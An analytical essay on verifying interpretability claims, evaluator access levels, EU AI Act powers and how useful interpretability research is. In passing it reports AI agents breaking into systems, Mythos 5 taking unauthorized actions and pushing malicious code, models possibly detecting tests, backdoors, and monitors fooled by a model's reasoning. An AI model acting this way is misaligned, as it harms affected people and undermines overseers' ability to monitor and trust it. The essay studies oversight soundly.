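As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation. Its report that month on AI research at Anthropic was a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes.

The terms of an investigation can limit it more than the investigators' skill does. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI let outside researchers study only the week its agents attacked Hugging Face, though the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. To repeat most interpretability results,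 a team would also need to rerun the model while recording its activity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is more independent because it runs its own tests. In 9 of its 43 runs of one cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's report, and both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

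A company that wants to give a newer model access to its systems needs to know which explanation is right. AISI could investigate by making its tests more realistic. With white-box access, it could also suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested and see whether the aggressive behaviour returned, using random directions as a control.

### How much access reviewers get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for testing what a model can do. A reviewer checking an interpretability finding needs the same kinds of access.

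| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Submit inputs and read outputs and written reasoning, including for versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability of each possible next token | Also detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
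| AL3 | Also read and change internal activity, and fine-tune toward any chosen objective | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, a reviewer can check whether a mechanism's predicted effects show up in the model's answers, but not whether the mechanism exists. At AL2, the reviewer can fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Repeating a probe or steering result requires at least part of AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they believed no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

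They argue that white-box access gives the most accurate results. Researchers who changed the internal activity of openly available models found harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts had missed. Even with all the training data, a reviewer who has only black-box access may find it very hard to detect backdoors like the one that inserts insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. Still, more access doesn't guarantee a better audit, since black-box tools did best in the auditing experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues.

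Developers object that deep access is a security risk. Even next-token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a reviewer who works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that reviewers can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The developer can also log what reviewers do, limit each person's access to what their task requires, and bind them with confidentiality agreements. More ambitious techniques would let a reviewer run a computation without seeing its secret parts, but Charnock and colleagues concede that these need to become more efficient and easier to operate.

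The other main objection is that staff have to set up the access, supervise the reviewers and answer their questions, perhaps while the company is preparing a release. The model may also change during a 20-day review, so that reviewers test a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single member of staff to coordinate each review. This would save negotiating time but wouldn't remove the conflict with the release date. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

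Charnock and colleagues add that companies often choose outside assessments, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing has shown only that it considers that much access worthwhile. Their case for AL2 is stronger, because developers have already granted most of its features to somebody, but AL2 isn't enough to repeat most interpretability work.

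An easier way to check some findings would be for a reviewer to write new test prompts, keep them secret until the test, and watch the developer run its probe on them. The developer would return the scores without handing over any weights or activations. This would test whether the probe works on unfamiliar inputs, though the reviewer would still have to trust that the developer was running the probe it had described.

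### What authorities can order

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover weights and internal activity, but the article doesn't name them.

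Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order risk reduction only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A troubling steering result in a system card therefore can't justify that order by itself, but it could justify a request for the full results and, if the answer is inadequate, an evaluation. Companies that refuse access or ignore an order face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

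These steps suit interpretability evidence well because the early ones do little harm if the finding is wrong. A weak finding may justify asking for the rates and control results that Anthropic's published account of Opus 4.7 lacked, but it would rarely justify a recall, which the company would probably challenge in court.

Companies that sign a voluntary EU code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The code doesn't define appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum and AL3 goes beyond current practice, so a signatory could probably meet its promise without letting evaluators see a model's internal activity. They do suggest that companies may provide access to this activity to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test.

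An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for audits from 2028. How far these audits can test an interpretability claim will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could pass a company whose deception probe doesn't work, as long as the company ran the probe when it said it would.

Embedded evaluators know more but have less power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them in September 2026, and by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic office space and hardware. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to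 them publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

NDTV's report says that model architecture is off limits but doesn't mention internal activity. The restriction could be an obstacle because anyone who records a model's activity learns part of its architecture, including how many layers it has and how many numbers each layer computes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after internal approval if the need is great enough. An evaluator who wants to repeat a steering experiment would probably have to ask Anthropic for them.

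Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic also chose METR, although METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Embedded evaluation and the Commission's oversight would be stronger together, for example if an embedded evaluator could tell the Commission which internal results to request.

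### Why a clean result doesn't prove that a mechanism is absent

A regulator would most like to hear that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, such as one for deceiving its users, but this is also the hardest claim to establish. Failing to find such a mechanism is good evidence that it is absent only if the method would probably have found it had it been there.

Suppose again that 5% of models are flawed and that a method wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table gives the chance that a model is flawed after the method finds nothing.

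| Share of flawed models the method detects | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.06% |

A method that detects only 10% of flawed models flags them no more often than sound ones, so a clean result is no evidence that a model is sound. If nobody has measured the detection rate, the regulator doesn't know which row applies. The regulator with a threshold of 1.0% needs a method that detects at least 83% of flawed models.

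Researchers can estimate a method's detection rate by planting flaws. An independent team could plant flaws in some copies of a model and give other copies similar but harmless training. The developer's interpretability team would examine all the copies without knowing which had flaws. If the method detected all 17 of 17 planted flaws, the regulator could be 95% confident that it detects more than 83% of flaws of this kind. One miss in 17 would lower that figure to about 75%. The method would have to detect all 59 of 59 planted flaws to establish a detection rate of 95% with the same confidence. The harmless copies would show how often the method raises false alarms.

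Even a perfect score applies only to flaws like the planted ones, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect are unusually easy to detect. Running a probe on a million more conversations also won't reveal deception that involves a direction the probe doesn't measure.

A second method helps if it tends to miss different flaws. Suppose two probes each detect 80% of flaws and make independent mistakes. If both find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.26%, low enough for the cautious regulator. If the second probe instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 1.2%.

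Methods that look independent can fail together. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis in METR's OpenAI investigation was also often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. A probe of internal activity might avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, but someone would have to test that on known cases.

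Searches for past incidents have the same weakness. In its March review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In January, an early version of that model had broken into real systems during a test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The incident wasn't part of public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but nobody knew about it when METR weighed the evidence.

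Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The scan also found all four known incidents, which is a useful check. But a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness may be such a weakness. The report lists it as possibly more common than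 Anthropic believes, and it could have distorted the tests of earlier models as well as the current assessment.

For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as a backdoor, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. A regulator can test parts of this claim without proving that no such misalignment exists. For example, the regulator could ask whether the company's monitors would block insecure code from a backdoored model before anyone used it. The company could answer by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and running that copy under the same monitors.

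## Why many findings never reach a decision, and whether they should have to

Most interpretability findings never reach a regulator or an executive deciding whether to approve a release. Researchers have tried to measure the influence these findings do have by tracing citations, surveying other researchers and reading reviewers' comments.

### What citations and reviewers can show

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied research on language processing. They built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them. Of the conference papers, 477 were about interpretability and analysis. The team also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

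Interpretability papers are well cited, but other papers have cited the leading ones mostly as background. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine-translation paper from the same year. Yet 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield were not substantially influenced by any interpretability paper, according to the citation database's influence rating.

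Mosbach and colleagues also looked at 456 papers outside the subfield that the database rated as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. About a third proposed new methods, which the researchers offer as evidence that the field changes how people build models. Their definition of the field includes studies of a model's behaviour, which weakens this evidence. For example, some of the new methods reduce bias and cite test sets of stereotypes, which anyone can use without looking inside a model.

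Orgad and colleagues call the influence found in this study mainly conceptual, and cite it for their claim that most citations don't credit the cited work with changing how models are built. The study sorted citations into background, methods and comparisons of results, not by whether they credited such a change, and it concluded that the field has had "a great impact". Mosbach worked on both papers, so they probably differ mainly in emphasis.

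Most respondents in the survey thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. 72% called it very important for research on bias, but 31% said it wasn't important for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because people in the field are judging the average paper, while others are judging the famous ones. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research, so the survey provides almost no evidence about product engineers.

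The other figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of submissions. Counting a paper whenever any reviewer objects makes the problem look larger. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would have objected to about 8% of papers. The figure could also understate the problem, because the workshop attracted people who wanted their work to be actionable, and some reviewers may have had doubts they didn't write down. *is interpretability for control or for science*, one attendee's account, describes a question to the closing panel whose premise was that other researchers often see little use in the field.

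A reviewer's opinion of a finding also doesn't show whether anyone used it. To find out, somebody would have to pick findings at random from, say, 2021, and ask the people who could have used them whether they did.

### Four barriers, and who can remove them

Orgad and colleagues blame several barriers, starting with what conferences reward. Conferences can accept a paper for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Image recognition researchers had to show better scores on shared tests, which moved from handwritten digits to ordinary photographs. Interpretability has no agreed test of this kind. A researcher can still add a demonstration to a paper, but it takes months and earns little credit. Conference organizers, universities and funders would have to change that. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-defined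 problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

Toy settings are easier for a researcher to abandon. Small models and artificial tasks make experiments easy to control, but the results may not hold for the systems people use. Anyone who can pay for the computing can study a larger model with public weights, so a funder can help by covering that cost.

Many tools also need a specialist to run them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents had chosen an explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Even in this experienced group, 23.5% hadn't known which method to choose. A team that wants outsiders to use its method should therefore publish working code and plain instructions. Keeping the code working for years takes paid engineers,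 and a research grant for a single paper rarely covers their salaries.

Researchers can do least about closed weights, because the developer has to grant access or run the method itself. They can study a model with public weights instead, but a finding about it may not apply to the commercial model that a hospital or bank has bought.

These barriers don't explain every case. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses the time when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had the weights, and the model was in use. Yet as far as the public knows, the company noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by ordinary analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Better interpretability tools or access would not have changed a decision that OpenAI had already made with simpler methods.

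### Whether anyone can predict what will be useful

Orgad and colleagues want actionability to be a core criterion for judging interpretability research, but they don't ask every paper to be immediately actionable. They call exploratory work "imperative" for the field. They argue that the field will have more influence if researchers keep track of what their insights let people do.

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, are stricter. They belong to the Google DeepMind team that adopted proxy tasks, and want those tasks to serve one goal, a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Researchers may explore freely for a limited time, and the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, the researchers should look for a task on which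 their insight helps. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two reasons for requiring a task. Researchers easily fool themselves, so they need a task to test whether an insight is true. A true insight may also be useless, so the task has to stand in for something that matters.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this way of planning steers people away from important discoveries. He asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. If he is right, a team that asks for a use after two weeks will abandon some of its best ideas.

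Orgad and colleagues cite Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) for much the same point as Ngo's. Bau does mention discoveries that nobody could have foreseen, but he mainly thinks questions about thinking, belief and meaning are worth asking for their own sake. People have wondered about them for millennia with only the human mind to study closely, and AI provides a second example that researchers can take apart. He would pursue these questions "even if there is no practical reason to answer" them. Several people in the survey by Mosbach and colleagues felt the same way, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Evidence about usefulness can't refute this view, but a funder who cares only about outcomes has no reason to accept it.

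Bau's historical example is Galileo, who built telescopes from Venetian glass. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because a telescope could show them distant ships. He then used one to look at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time, Bau agreed and added this context to his essay. Galileo was pursuing a question he cared about, though he couldn't have known what he would see. He also depended on glassmakers who had learned to make fine lenses for spectacles. His story is a good argument for curiosity about an important question, and it gives no reason to think that practical work hinders such curiosity.

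Potts lists other fields that people once dismissed, such as number theory before modern encryption and neural networks until recently. The list is a good reason to be cautious about dismissing a field, but a funder can't use it to estimate how often curiosity-driven research proves useful, because it leaves out the subjects that stayed obscure.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. They agree that some people should do it but disagree among themselves about how much the field needs. They think too many people already do it, because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. Their dispute with Ngo is therefore partly about how much of the field's research should be undirected, and neither side has measured how often each kind of research succeeds.

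The disagreement is also about timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a focused project has a 30% chance of producing a useful result within two years, while an exploratory one has a 10% chance of producing a result worth five times as much after ten years. If the focused project's result is worth 1, that project is worth 0.3 on average. The exploratory project is worth 0.5 multiplied by the chance that a result in ten years won't come too late. It is the better choice only if that chance is above 60%, or above 15% if its result would be worth 20 times as much. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years will therefore tend to side with Nanda and colleagues, and someone who expects rare but enormous discoveries will tend to side with Ngo, even if they agree about everything else.

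### Whether a task score displaces understanding

A team could choose a good task and still learn little from it. Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* distinguishes between learning something real about a model and improving a number, such as the share of lies a monitor catches. Yogesh fears that the second measure of success will replace the first. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are compared with those of black-box methods that don't need that work. Research would then survive by winning that comparison, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model better.

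Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic admits that the text can describe things that aren't in the activity, and that nobody can tell which part of the activity produced it. He concludes that the method doesn't explain the model and may not be safe to use as a monitor. But the example doesn't show that optimizing for a score caused these faults. A better task would help expose them by including cases where the correct answer is that a concept is absent.

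Tasks can also test understanding directly. For example, Nanda and colleagues suggest predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. This works only if understanding the model's internals is the best way to score well, and in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read internal activity didn't improve such predictions.

Yogesh's complaint about unequal costs is right only for some decisions. A company that needs a monitor today should buy the one that works best for the price, however much extra work went into the others. A laboratory deciding what to study for the next five years should be more patient with a new method, because it often starts out worse than one that engineers have been improving for years.

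According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, explores a strange behaviour freely until it has an explanation, then often checks that explanation with an objective task. Lindsey finds such tasks less helpful earlier on. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually good at working this way and don't expect most researchers to manage with so few restrictions.

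### Whether definitions have to come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before establishing what an explanation is for or how to tell a good one from a bad one. They want researchers to give these questions priority, but not to stop developing methods.

One objection is that deep learning succeeded with very little theory. They reply that deep-learning researchers could at least tell when they were making progress, because predictions became more accurate. Explanation methods have no such signal, so inventing more of them is likely to add to the confusion. In their own survey, 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 different techniques.

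Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, go further and call current research "ill-posed", because existing definitions provide no way to test whether a model is interpretable. Their central condition is that a person can predict the model's output. Formally, if someone translates the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer, that answer must match the model's output translated into the same terms.

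Nobody could check this for every input, since even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the model to discard information that doesn't matter for the task, use concepts that mean the same to the user, and have a structure the user can reason about. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who meet exactly one of two criteria. The model is interpretable to someone who can think about combinations of criteria, but not to someone who can only add up points for each one, because adding points can't reproduce the rule.

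By this standard, feature attribution doesn't make a model interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues also reject sparse autoencoders when the mapping from their features to the output has no definite structure. Some researchers doubt that a universal definition is possible, because what people can understand varies with the person and the task. Barbiero and colleagues answer that their conditions already refer to a particular user. They present the four conditions as a hypothesis and ask other researchers to test whether these cover what people mean by interpretability.

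Barbiero and colleagues call a definition actionable when it tells researchers how to design and test a model, whereas Orgad and colleagues call research actionable when it changes someone's decision. A recruiter might be able to predict every score a simple résumé screener gives and still have nothing to do differently.

Google's probe for cyber-attack requests met a practical need without any agreed definition of interpretability. Google had to define the decision, which errors mattered and how serious each one was relative to the others. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for much the same when they say researchers should state the task, the user and what counts as success. They largely agree with Orgad and colleagues on this, and the two groups differ mostly about what to do first.

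### Whether only safety uses count

Some researchers think interpretability should serve only to make AI safer. They regard improvements in performance as a hazard, because a finding that makes models more capable may speed the arrival of dangerous systems that no one can yet control. On this view, using a finding to improve a product can be worse than not using it, and a count of the decisions that findings changed would include harmful uses along with beneficial ones.

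Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance. Potts goes further and advises the field to diversify away from AI safety. In August 2025 he saw no convincing safety success from interpretability, and thought the gains so far had come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and careful software design. If he had to assess a model's risk himself, he would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

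The two sides could agree about what a finding did and still disagree about whether to welcome it. For example, a cheaper way to train a model saves a hospital money but also helps a company that is racing to build something dangerous. Research driven by curiosity has the same problem. One person pointed out to Ngo that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

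### A paper, a programme or a field

Many of these positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different things. Nanda and colleagues give advice about individual projects. Bau divides his laboratory's work into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and answering scientific questions. He considers helping people learn the most important of the three, and one of his examples is the chess study with grandmasters, which Orgad and colleagues also count as actionable. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods presented as helping users, but exempt research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding.

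Mosbach and colleagues intend their recommendations for the whole field, not as a checklist for individual papers. They also ask whether to judge a field by its average paper or its standout ones. Suppose 100 exploratory papers lead to one discovery that changes how every company trains its models. The field has succeeded, even though 99 of the papers changed nothing outside it. A reviewer who demanded a practical use from each paper might have rejected all 100, unless they could recognize the valuable one in advance.

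Orgad and colleagues say that not all work has to be actionable, but they also offer a checklist for researchers and want actionability to be a common criterion for evaluation. If conferences added it to their review forms, reviewers could mark down exploratory papers for not being actionable, even when they were never meant to be. It is unclear how Orgad and colleagues would handle this.

Reviewers could hold papers to their own claims. In the literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76% of explainability papers demonstrated or discussed a practical effect, but few included a study with users. Some effects can be tested without one, as when an engineer checks whether a model runs faster. But if a paper claims that its method will help doctors, a reviewer can reasonably ask whether any doctor has tried the method. A paper that claims only to describe a mechanism should have to show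 that the description is true.

It is better to judge the usefulness of a research programme over several years than the usefulness of each finding. A funder could ask a laboratory every three or four years which outside decisions its findings had changed, and accept a few good examples from a long list of papers. The funder would still have to decide how many years without an example are too many. That depends partly on how much time is left, which people disagree about.

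### Induction heads and the Mamba architecture

Defenders of basic interpretability research often cite induction heads as an example of a discovery that later proved useful. An induction head is a part of a language model that helps it continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the head uses the earlier mention to make "Okafor" a more likely next word. Researchers described these heads in 2021 and 2022 in transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots.

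Orgad and colleagues write that this discovery directly influenced Mamba, a rival architecture by Gu and Dao. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier word. Older state-space models updated the summary the same way for every word, but Mamba's updates depend on the word, so it can keep a name and discard filler. The connection is plausible, because a model can't repeat "Okafor" later if it hasn't kept the name.

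Potts also credits induction heads with better state-space models, but he names two others, H3 and BASED. Neither he nor Orgad and colleagues quote the designers on how they developed the models. Their statements are therefore stronger evidence that experts in the field believe in the influence than that it happened, particularly for Mamba.

The designers may have read about induction heads, seen what state-space models lacked, and designed a model that supplied it. They may have used the idea only to test a design they already had. Or they may have noticed from ordinary tests that state-space models were bad at recalling earlier text, and cited the work on induction heads to explain why. The finding clearly led to the design only in the first case, and even then the poor test results might have led someone to the same solution. Drafts and notes from the time would help to settle which happened,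 as would the designers' recollections, though people tend to remember their ideas as developing more neatly than they did.

Even if the influence on Mamba was real, it wouldn't settle the wider dispute. Ngo could say that nobody would have predicted it in 2021. Nanda and colleagues could answer that the original research would have passed a simple task anyway, because the theory predicts that a model without these heads will be worse at continuing repeated patterns. People who count only safety uses would see a more efficient architecture as a reason to worry about publishing such findings.
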